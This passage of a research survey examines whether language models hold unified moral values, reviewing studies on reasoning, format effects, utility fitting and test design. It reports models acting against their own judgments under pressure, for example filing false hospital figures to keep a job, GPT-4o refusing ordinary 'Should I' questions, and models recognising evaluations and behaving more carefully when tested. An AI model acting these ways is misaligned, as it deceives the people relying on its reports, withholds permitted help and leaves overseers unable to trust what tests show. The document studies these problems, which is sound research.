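Reasoning first also changed the choices. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. Models can give more duty-based reasons and still save more people because Samway and colleagues count treating all lives as equal as a duty-based reason, and models that often gave this reason also tended to save the larger group. The researchers suggest that a model forced to choose first may rely on associations with kinds of people, for example by saving one doctor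 over five criminals, and then justify the choice by its outcome.

They also compared six models trained to reason with similar ordinary models told to reason first. All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often, and five of them gave more outcome-based reasons. So training a model to reason shifted its reasons in the opposite direction from telling it to reason before choosing.

Some apparent effects of reasoning come from the wording of the question. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian than GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves five. Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with newer models and other wordings in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, and the difference disappeared. GPT-4o had often refused to answer "Should I...?", which made it look less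 utilitarian. When asked whether the act was morally permissible, it gave the utilitarian answer 99% of the time. Some difference remained in the footbridge dilemma, where saving the five requires pushing someone to their death.

Reasoning prompts may also have little effect on the kind of justification a model gives. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) posed six classic dilemmas to 13 models in three ways: directly, with an instruction to think step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. They sorted the replies by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the replies, compared with about 20% in people, and the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference.

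Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners, but this doesn't show whether step-by-step reasoning changed any verdicts. They also report that some models combined high-stage justifications with lower-stage choices, and that this was least common in the largest models trained to reason. That result is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices, and people at any stage can favour or oppose stealing a drug to save a life.

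### From judgment to action

Reblitz-Richardson ran the most direct test of whether reasoning brings a model's actions closer to its judgments, using the two models that had shown a gap, OLMo-3 and Meta's version of Llama 3.1. Before acting, each model had up to 512 tokens either to reason about what was at stake or, as a control, to restate the situation without evaluating it. The table shows how reasoning changed the probability of the violating option, compared with restating.

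| | OLMo-3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning finished within the limit | 8% | 90% |
| Change in probability, with pressure | −0.077 | −0.350 |
| Change in probability, pressure removed | −0.052 | −0.208 |
| Share of the probability left, with pressure | 72% | 30% |
| Share of the probability left, pressure removed | 73% | 32% |

Reasoning made violations less likely in both models, and the control shows that this was not just because they wrote more before acting. The effect may have been smaller in OLMo-3 because the limit nearly always cut its reasoning short. Llama 3.1 improved even with 64 tokens of reasoning.

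Reasoning reduced violations by about the same proportion with or without pressure, so it seems to discourage violations in general rather than counter temptation specifically. It can still narrow the gap that pressure creates. For example, if pressure raises the probability of a violation from 0.3 to 0.5, and reasoning cuts each probability to 30% of its original value, the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.06.

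Part of reasoning's effect may come from reminding the model of the rule. Reblitz-Richardson added a sentence naming the norm at stake to OLMo-3's restatement, without any reasoning. This produced about a third of the reduction that reasoning did, although the estimate ranges from 18% to 64%.

In nearly all of these scenarios, the option that followed the rule also did less harm. Reblitz-Richardson therefore tested 264 new scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule would let an absent person suffer a loss. The model could obey the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which respected the rule but came too late to help.

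Reasoning made all three models tested on these scenarios less likely to protect the absent person. OLMo-3 moved towards obeying the rule. Llama 3.1 moved towards contacting the approver. Its probability of breaking the rule fell by only 0.050, about a seventh of the reduction in the original scenarios. The smaller drop may mean that the model gave some weight to the harm, but the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways.

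The third model, GPT-OSS-20B, broke the rule to protect the person in 140 of 258 scenarios when it answered immediately, but in only 65 after reasoning. The model also gave a separate judgment after reasoning. In 31 cases this judgment favoured either the immediate action or the reasoned one, and in 25 of those it favoured the reasoned one. So reasoning did bring the model's actions closer to its judgments, but both could favour the rule over the person it harmed. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of the scenarios and would have broken the rule in nine.

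Reasoning did less to align advice with stated values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. For each one, a model indicated whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security and achievement. It then wrote one piece of advice immediately and, separately, another after four steps of reasoning. Another model identified the values in the advice, and the researchers scored how well these matched the stated ones. A perfect match scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.30.

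| Model | Immediate advice | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

These scores cover about 500 of the situations, and GPT-4o's match also fell slightly on the full set. The models stated their values for each situation, so the mismatch cannot come only from comparing abstract principles with concrete cases, as it might in earlier studies.

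The scoring makes the mismatch hard to interpret, though. If a model says that advice about moving abroad should encourage both security and independence, but its reply discusses only security, independence counts as neutral and the score falls. A good reply may leave out several values that the model would endorse, so reasoning might lower the score by making the advice more focused. Without a control like the restatement in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, we also cannot tell whether the content of the reasoning or the longer task caused the drop.

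Rakshit and colleagues call this pattern "pseudo-deliberation", partly because models often mentioned values such as achievement and power in their reasoning but left them out of the advice. But deliberation often involves considering a value and deciding that it matters less. The researchers also found that rewriting the advice to match the stated values worked better than correcting the reasoning beforehand. The rewriting system used the same kind of value detector as the scoring, so some of its advantage may come from editing the advice until the detector found the required values.

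## What it would take for a model to have unified values

Reasoning makes some of a model's answers agree more closely, while others still differ. Whether this makes its values more unified depends on which of at least four meanings of "unified" we use.

A model's values could be unified in any of four senses. The model could give the same verdict whether it advises, rates, chooses from a list or checks an answer. Its verdicts could vary with the format but reflect one stance once a researcher corrects for its answer habits. Its priorities could form a coherent ranking, so that if it puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, it doesn't put obedience above honesty. Or its actions as an agent could follow the moral judgments it makes as an observer.

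Four invented models show how these can come apart.

| Invented model | Same verdict in every format | One stance behind the answers | Coherent ranking | Judgment governs action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A answers "no" to almost every yes/no question but is otherwise consistent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B condemns false reports in every format but files one when its job is at stake | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
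| C judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than cruelty, and acts accordingly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| D puts honesty above loyalty whenever it compares them but sides with loyalty when it gives advice | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because D has two conflicting judgments, and whatever it does can match only one of them.

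A model's ranking can be coherent without being complete. It may have gaps where two values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions, which give every outcome a number, neglect this possibility.

### From disagreement to no values

According to one argument, language models have no values, because a model's verdict on a case changes with the format and anything with values would reach the same verdict in every format.

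The evidence supports the claim that verdicts change with the task, often by much more than the noise floor. The claim that unified values require the same verdict in every task is weaker. Model A has firm values and would fail that test, and some real models resemble it. In Huang's experiment, models contradicted themselves on yes/no questions but gave fairly steady ratings. Disagreement between tasks is therefore evidence that a model lacks a stance only after a researcher has allowed for its answer habits.

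Some disagreement remains even then. Answer habits matter most when a model is near a tie, so any disagreement they cause should shrink when the model's judgment is steady. Reblitz-Richardson tested this for the judgment-action gap in OLMo-3, using three increasingly strict standards for what counted as the model's judgment. The loosest required a stable answer to the original question. The next also required most of four wordings to agree on whether to break the norm, and the strictest required all four to produce the same option. The table gives the average probability of the violating option, with figures for the versions without pressure in brackets.

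| Standard for the judgment | Scenarios | Acting | Judging | Gap added by pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answer to the original question | 136 | 0.44 (0.28) | 0.26 (0.16) | 0.054 |
| Most wordings agree | 127 | 0.43 (0.28) | 0.24 (0.16) | 0.063 |
| All wordings give the same option | 67 | 0.41 (0.26) | 0.18 (0.11) | 0.079 |

Pressure raised the probability of acting wrongly by about the same amount under the loosest and strictest standards (0.16 and 0.15), but its effect on the judgment fell from 0.10 to 0.07. So where the model's judgments were steadier, pressure also changed them less, but it affected the model's actions about as much.

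The growth in the gap from 0.054 to 0.079 is uncertain. The 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.021 to 0.086 and 0.029 to 0.128), and the cruder count of majority actions showed no detectable gap under the strictest standard. The 0.079 may also be inflated, because Reblitz-Richardson used the same four wordings to choose the scenarios and to measure the judgments. A scenario was more likely to qualify if those wordings happened to make the violation look bad, which would also widen the measured gap. Choosing scenarios with two of the wordings and measuring with the other two would avoid this. Still, the gap did not fade, which it should have done if unsteady judgments had caused it.

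A single explanation could still cover both results if acting added a constant bias towards the violation, like a model's habitual bias towards "no". Such a bias should multiply the odds of a violation by about the same amount everywhere, but the multiple seems to vary. In the versions without pressure, the odds were about 2.0 times as high for acting as for judging across all 136 scenarios, and about 2.8 times as high in the 67 with the steadiest judgments. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages.

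Answer habits and the judgment-action gap therefore probably have different causes, although Huang and Reblitz-Richardson tested different models and neither measured both effects in the same model. If so, a developer could remove every answer habit from a model and still find it entering false figures for the hospital. Like B, that model would have a stance but would not reliably act on it.

### Do people meet the standard?

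Many people would have no values if having values required giving the same verdict in every format. In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies of moral reasoning and behaviour. Most found that people who reasoned in more mature ways also behaved better, but the relation was often modest. Many measured the kind of reasons people gave, not whether they thought a particular act was wrong, so someone who reasoned maturely but cheated may not have acted against their own verdict.

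Tassy and colleagues (2013) came closer to the comparison researchers now make with models. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, they asked people whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, and whether they would do it. People were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice than to call it acceptable. Both answers were hypothetical, so this is a difference between answers to two questions, like the differences *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* found in models.

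In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), participants saw two cages and believed that five mice in one were about to get a painful electric shock. They could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage instead. No mouse received a shock. People who only imagined this situation were about twice as likely to let the five mice be shocked as people who faced it. Participants' answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas also did not predict whether they pressed the button.

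We do not conclude that people have no values because their judgments are inconsistent, so we should not conclude this about models from similar evidence. But this reasoning covers only the kinds of inconsistency that people share. Cheung and colleagues found that the models leaned towards "no" and their human participants did not, so the comparison with people is no reason to treat that lean as less of a defect.

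Human inconsistency doesn't lower the standard for relying on a model. A hospital that lets a model file its reports needs true figures, even if many employees would have lied. Ajayi and colleagues argue that coherent values are probably necessary for trusting an agent in untested situations, because otherwise its past choices are a poor guide to its next one. A model could be at least as consistent as the average person and still be too unpredictable to meet this requirement.

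On the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, to believe something is to have a typical cluster of dispositions to speak, act, think and feel in ways that fit the belief. His example is Juliet, a white professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a Black student makes an insightful comment than when other students do. Because Juliet has only part of the cluster, Schwitzgebel concludes that she is in between believing and not believing, and that her sincere statements are not enough to show that she believes it.

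On this account, a full description of what OLMo-3 thinks Dana should do would include its answers both as an observer and as Dana, and there may be no further fact about whether it "really" thinks Dana should enter the true figure. We also don't have to decide whether a model's choices or its explanations express its true priorities when the two differ, as they did for Freedman and Toni. But the account fits models imperfectly, because Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and it is an open question whether models have such experiences.

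### From agreement to real values

The opposite argument is that if several readouts show a model favouring the same things, the best explanation may be that it has values which produce its answers and guide what it does. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument of this kind.

They used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They repeated each question in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome. In their formula, μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the standard bell curve:

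P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. A model with no consistent preferences would fit such a formula badly.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% if every choice were random. The rankings also stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, changed the option labels or put unrelated software logs before the questions, so answer habits are very unlikely to explain the rankings.

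Three further results strengthen the case. Linear probes could predict the utilities from larger models' internal activity. These models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible outcomes. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems that nobody deliberately gave them.

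Even leading models sometimes chose "A" (or "B") whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because their formula fits better when they average over both orders and treat such answers as an even split. This agrees with Huang's finding that habits show up when the options are nearly tied. However, averaging would cancel a preference for a letter whether or not it expressed indifference, so the better fit doesn't show that it did.

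Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when indifference was an allowed answer. Forced choices can make a very slight preference look like a definite priority. This matters most for the exchange rates, the best-known results in *Utility Engineering*. For example, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

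To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N people from a country as a × ln(N) + b. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is:

e^((b₁ − b₂)/a)

A rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 between the two values of b when a = 1, but only 0.46 when a = 0.2. The same rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives.

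### Does a coherent ranking grow with capability?

Later tests partly confirm that preferences become more coherent as models improve. Among the 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*, the more capable ones had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. These were preferences between tasks, and every model preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgments.

Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend in their test of gradually improved outcomes. They argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. For three sizes of GPT-5.4, the table shows how often better versions of an outcome did at least as well as worse ones at every step.

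| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less coherent than the middle one, with or without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three of these models, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5, an open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

These scores also have a weakness, because a model that ignored the improvements completely would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score (80.1% with reasoning), and its average preference hardly changed from the worst version to the best. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of comparisons with a statistically clear upward trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models becoming less sensitive to the improvements. Low sensitivity is not always a fault, since a model should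 still prefer a large fall in poverty to a slightly better kayak.

Both sets of results can be right. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, so cycles should be rare even if the model's preferences are rough. Neighbouring versions of one outcome are close in value, so small effects of wording can reverse their order. Larger models may have a coherent broad ranking and still be unreliable about fine distinctions, which many moral dilemmas involve.

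### Does the ranking guide behaviour?

A model's ranking of outcomes could be coherent and still have little influence on what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They fitted each model's utilities, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models compared the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

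The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons (interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the ranking had no detectable effect on quality. The models could have written better texts, since those written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time.

This is good evidence that the rankings did not work as incentives, but a conscientious translator would work just as hard whichever charity benefited. Most of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different countries, religions or species, so a model could prefer one and still think the other well worth funding. When the sponsor supported something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no sponsor. So consequences could affect the models' work, even though their rankings of mostly good outcomes did not.

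Preferences inferred from a model's choices can still predict its other choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results and found that the preferences inferred from these choices described later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

The evidence therefore supports the premise, in the argument from agreement, that different readouts can reveal the same priorities, at least in broad outline. It doesn't show whether those priorities guide what a model does when nobody asks it to choose between them. Model B would still file the false report even though its ratings, rankings and yes/no answers would show the same agreement.

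### From different roles to separate policies

Another explanation is that a model has a separate set of values for each role. If a single set of values would carry over between roles, then a model that judges one way as an observer and acts another way as an employee may be a collection of separate policies, meaning rules that link situations to responses.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was one politician or another and fitted its utilities each time. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The same weights can produce different rankings in different roles, so a coherent ranking does not by itself reveal the model's own values. Nor do the different rankings show that the model has several sets of values, since an actor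 can play both politicians well without holding the values of both.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same choices with no context and while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, without giving them a character to play. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but exchange rates between outcomes typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. In a separate test, models compared countries on traits such as culture and democracy. Their choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons between contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least.

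Trhlik and colleagues describe the result as a "context-indexed family of stances". This is compatible with the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found, because the software logs in their test had nothing to do with the choice, while a video script gives the model a speaker and an audience. So some of the changes may be good ghostwriting, in which the model chooses what suits somebody's video without changing its own priorities.

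The evidence supports the premise that a model's verdicts change with its role. It is harder to establish whether the roles have separate values behind them, because any set of policies can also be described as one policy that takes the role into account. A judge who is strict in court and gentle at home may apply the same values in both places. It would be more informative to change a model in one role and see whether the change carries over to others. Results so far are mixed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made a model's verdicts steadier without making it a steadier judge of arguments, but the probes that Pradhan and colleagues trained on one task also worked on others. A model need not judge differently as an observer than as an agent, since post-training seems to determine whether it does.

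Philosophers have described a similar condition in people. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis explains that his beliefs were in fragments and that different fragments guided him in different situations, so he never used them all at once. Robert Stalnaker presents a related view in *Inquiry* (1984), that a person can have several separate belief states, each of which explains what they do in one kind of situation, and that part of reasoning is bringing them together.

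Fragmented values fall between a single set of values and a collection of unrelated policies. Lewis's fragments of belief belonged to one person partly because they could correct each other. When he put them together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

Something similar may happen when a model reasons before it acts. Thinking about the stakes brought the actions of OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 closer to their judgments, as we would expect if observer and agent are fragments of one system. But Lewis's beliefs stayed corrected, whereas a model that reconciles its answers in one conversation normally starts the next with the same weights and no memory of reconciling them.

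## How to test a model whose verdict changes with the format

Noise, answer habits and small changes in the question can make a model with one set of values look as if it has several. To tell these apart, a researcher first has to decide what the score will be used for. A company that offers advice about quarrels needs to know what its users will conclude from the replies. A hospital that lets a model file its reports needs to know which figures the model will enter, and could find out from a few hundred realistic reporting tasks without asking for the model's opinions. Someone who wants to know the model's stance needs to ask the same question in several equivalent ways, including some that no user would choose.

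### Start with the format people will use

A test meant to predict a model's behavior in use should include the format people will use. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, from October 2025, shows what can go wrong otherwise. It gave 17 models a standard moral questionnaire that measures concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, using statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being". The models also advised people facing everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. Two more questionnaires measured sexism and racism, and the study compared those scores with reference letters and housing recommendations the models wrote.

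Models that scored higher on a concern in the questionnaires did not reliably show more of it in their advice. Across the models, the rank correlation between the two was only weakly positive for one of the three subjects and negative for the other two, sexism and racism. On those two, the models with the least prejudiced answers tended to write the more biased letters and recommendations.

Some of the usual checks would not have revealed this. Rewording the statements changed most models' answers no more than it changed those of 150 people in the United States. Scores on the different questionnaires also correlated much as psychological theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. Reversing the answer options did reveal a problem, since Qwen 2.5 7B then kept only 19% of its answers about sexism. But a model might pass all of these checks and still give advice that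 its questionnaire scores did not predict.

The study is too small to show that questionnaires are useless. It compared scores with behaviour for only 16 models, after excluding one that did not follow the instructions well enough. With a sample that small, a true correlation of zero could easily produce an estimate anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The questionnaires also contain general statements, while the advice concerns particular cases, so the format may not explain the lack of a clear correlation. Still, a company that wants to predict a model's advice has little reason to rely on a questionnaire when it can test the advice directly.

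The format of use also includes how much irrelevant material surrounds the moral question. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had people compare six models' answers to 12 published moral cases with answers from members of the public. The researchers chose the best human answer to each case, yet no model did significantly worse on any of five points, such as picking out the relevant facts or noticing missing information. They then wrote new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding those facts.

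The clutter may not explain the whole reversal, because the new cases were also unpublished, while the models may have seen the old ones in training. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind today's. But an agent that reads a hospital's email will come across Dana's problem among invoices and meeting requests, and testing it with a tidy paragraph about the emergency-room wait does not show whether it would notice the problem there.

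### Change one thing at a time

Every format should present the same facts, preferably in the same words, with only the final question changed. The facts include anything the user reveals about their own opinion. Tennant and colleagues found that when a user said which course they favoured, the models' judgments moved towards it by up to 6.5% on average. If the user sounds worried in the advice version and neutral in the rating version, the researcher can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the worry.

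Researchers should vary the task separately from the answer code, which is the set of words, letters or numbers in which the model must reply. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model to judge Dana's case in a sentence and to act as Dana by choosing a letter. The model picks the true figure in 90% of its judgments and 60% of its actions. Either the task or the code could have caused the difference. To find out which, the researcher would also ask the model to judge the case by choosing a letter and to act as Dana in a sentence.

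| | Answers in a sentence | Answers with a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Judges what Dana should do | 90% | 80% |
| Acts as Dana | 70% | 60% |

Here the model picks the true figure 20 percentage points less often when acting, under either code, and 10 points less often when using a letter, in either task. If it had picked the true figure in 88% of the sentences it wrote as Dana, acting would have lowered the rate by 20 points with letters but only 2 with sentences. There would then be no single effect of acting to report, and the hospital would want to know which code its own software uses.

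### Repeat the identical prompt

Suppose a model condemns an act with probability 0.9 in format A and 0.6 in format B. A researcher who draws one reply in each format will see them disagree whenever one condemns the act and the other does not:

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

A flip rate of 42% sounds like strong evidence that the format matters. But two replies in format A disagree with each other 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and two replies in format B disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The average is 33%, so only 9 of the 42 points come from the change of format. Those 9 points are the square of the difference between the probabilities, (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, and the same holds for any two probabilities p and q:

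[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The first bracket is the disagreement across formats, and the second is the average disagreement within them. The correction requires measuring the noise in both formats. If a researcher used only format A's noise floor of 18%, changing the format would seem to add 24 points of disagreement. With only format B's 48%, verdicts would seem to differ less across the two formats than within one.

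The 9 points understate what a user would notice, since the probability of condemnation fell by 30 points. Because the change is squared, a fall of 10 points would add only one point to the flip rate. It is therefore better to report the change in probability as well. When that change is averaged over many cases, however, increases and decreases can cancel out. If format B raised the probability by 30 points in half the cases and lowered it by 30 points in the other half, the average change would be zero, but the excess disagreement would still be 9 points.

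Comparing majority verdicts would hide the change, since the model condemns the act more than half the time in both formats. Setting the temperature to 0 could also hide it. But if the company runs the model at temperature 1, four in ten users in format B would still receive the other verdict.

Measuring one case precisely takes many repeats. With 20 replies in each format, the margin of error on the estimated difference of 0.30 would be about 0.25, and with 100 replies it would fall to about 0.11. Learning about cases in general takes more cases. Huang based margins of error on the number of dilemmas, not the number of replies, because another thousand replies about the rope ladder would not show how a model judges a new dilemma.

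### Let the model decline to give a verdict

At least one version of each task should let the model answer that neither side is right, that it depends, or that it needs to know more. The researcher should count these answers separately from refusals and replies the software could not read. Huang, for example, recorded "no clear commitment" and refusals on policy grounds as different outcomes.

Leaving out neutral answers can change the result. Suppose a model judges an act 100 times by replying with a letter and 100 times by giving advice. The letter replies condemn the act 90 times and excuse it 10 times. The advice condemns it 45 times, excuses it 15 times and takes no position 40 times. Without the neutral answers, 75% of the advice condemns the act, which is fairly close to the 90% for letter replies. But only 45% of users would read that the act was wrong. The 75% figure is more useful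 for studying the model's stance, and the 45% figure is more useful for running the advice service.

A forced choice is still worth including alongside the free one, since neutral answers can hide a steady leaning.

### Match the control to the doubt

Further conditions cost money, so each one should answer a particular doubt about the result.

| Doubt | What to add | What would confirm the doubt |
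|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the word "no" | The reversed question | The model keeps the word and so reverses its verdict |
| The model prefers affirming, or prefers a position | Neutral labels, with their meanings and order swapped independently | The verdict follows the role or position of the answer |
| The judge misreads free text | A second judge model and human coders | The readers find different verdicts in the same reply |
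| Playing a role changes the answer even without temptation | A twin case with the pressure removed | The gap is just as large in the twin |
| The test could not have detected a gap | An order to break the norm | Even the order produces no gap |

A second judge model should come from a different company, because related models may make the same mistakes. Huang also swapped the order in which the judge saw the possible outcomes, replaced the outcomes' names with neutral labels and repeated the judgments. Two judges can still share an error, such as treating every hedge as a verdict, so people should also code a sample without knowing which format produced each reply. Huang personally coded a sample of difficult replies blind, which is useful, but coders with no stake in the result would be better.

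None of the controls in the table shows that a model responds to the right things. A model that condemned every act would pass them all by giving the same verdict in every format. So a test also needs some changes that should alter the verdict, to detect a model that rigidly ignores relevant facts. Tennant and colleagues had another model invent a new fact that counted against the tested model's advice. When the advice was to expose a holiday resort's unethical practices, for example, the user might reply that they had no internet connection and were leaving in two hours.

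*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives a practical reason for building tests out of changes like these. Before using a model to grade moral answers, a researcher has to establish that the grader is morally competent, which is the problem the test was supposed to solve. Checking whether an answer stays the same after an irrelevant change does not require a competent grader. A relevant change is harder to score, since reasonable people may disagree about whether a new fact is strong enough to reverse the verdict.

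### Report each format before averaging

Suppose a hospital's model always rejects false reports when it rates them, chooses from a list or checks an answer, but files the true figure in only 70% of runs when it acts. Its average over the four formats is 92.5%. Adding a fifth format in which it does perfectly would raise the average to 94% without making the filed reports any more accurate. The hospital needs to know how often the model files the true figure, so the results for each format should be reported before any average.

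Averaging is reasonable when the differences between the versions have no meaning. A researcher who wants to know a model's stance should average over both option orders and over different labels, because this cancels a preference for one position or letter. Averaging is also reasonable when a company knows how often people will use each format. If four fifths of requests ask for advice and one fifth ask for a rating, an average with those weights estimates how often users will get each verdict.

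Averaging over the order of the options can give a fair estimate of a model's stance but a poor prediction of its verdicts when the order is fixed. If a model condemns an act 90% of the time when "wrong" comes first and 10% when it comes last, the average is 50%. That is a fair estimate of its stance, which may be close to a tie, but a company whose form always puts "wrong" first will get condemnation 90% of the time.

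### Good reasons as well as steady verdicts

A model could pass all of these tests by repeating views from its training data. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) therefore distinguishes moral performance, or giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, or giving them because of what matters morally. Joshua May, a co-author, explained the paper's recommendations to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site.

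Some researchers recommend new cases designed so that a model can't pass by guessing the expected answer, since the standard cases and the commentary on them are probably in models' training data. They also recommend repeating each case with different wording and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Finally, they recommend that each case include details that can be changed, some relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while changing the day of the lie from Monday to Tuesday makes no difference.

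Their remaining problem is pluralism, since moral norms vary across cultures and professions. They do not think a clever test can solve it, and suggest that it may take an international effort to write evaluations for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem somewhat differently, saying that a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks without holding any of them steadily. A changed verdict could then mean that the new format brought out a different outlook. A researcher could test this by asking for reasons in each format and checking whether they change with the verdict, although stated reasons can mislead.

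*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as the majority view of paid annotators. Only 28 measured consistency across similar cases or repeated questions, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. Several of the experiments on format are newer than the survey, so the share of papers that measure consistency may have risen.

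Snoswell and colleagues recommend replacing tidy cases with the unfiltered material an agent would see. They think that finding the relevant facts is 99% of the work, and a model skips it when a test presents only those facts. They also recommend paying less attention to whether a verdict matches a reference answer, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. Instead, a model should reach verdicts within a reasonable range, support them with adequate reasons and treat similar cases alike, and any mistakes it makes should be understandable.

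A model can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, it might blame nobody for the quarrel over the tea in one format and mildly blame the man in another. Both verdicts are reasonable, but the model is inconsistent, and a single score for "reasonableness" would not show the inconsistency.

They also recommend testing steerability, which is how well a model adapts its moral outlook when its users or their community ask it to. A model can be steerable and still consistent. A user's request to judge by the rules of a religious tradition is a good reason for it to change its verdict, whereas relabelling the options "1" and "2" is not. Researchers should therefore keep any instruction about moral outlook the same when they test the effect of format, and keep the format the same when they test steerability.

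### When the model recognises a test

If a model behaves more carefully when a prompt looks like a test, two formats may produce different verdicts for that reason alone. For example, a dilemma about a runaway car with a single-letter answer looks like a test, while a long message about a girlfriend's anxiety looks like it came from a user.

Recent models often recognise tests. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing evaluations as tests 99.72% of the time. OpenAI greatly reduced that rate by recreating the conditions of real use, so the model was probably responding to something about the older tests rather than taking most real conversations for tests too.

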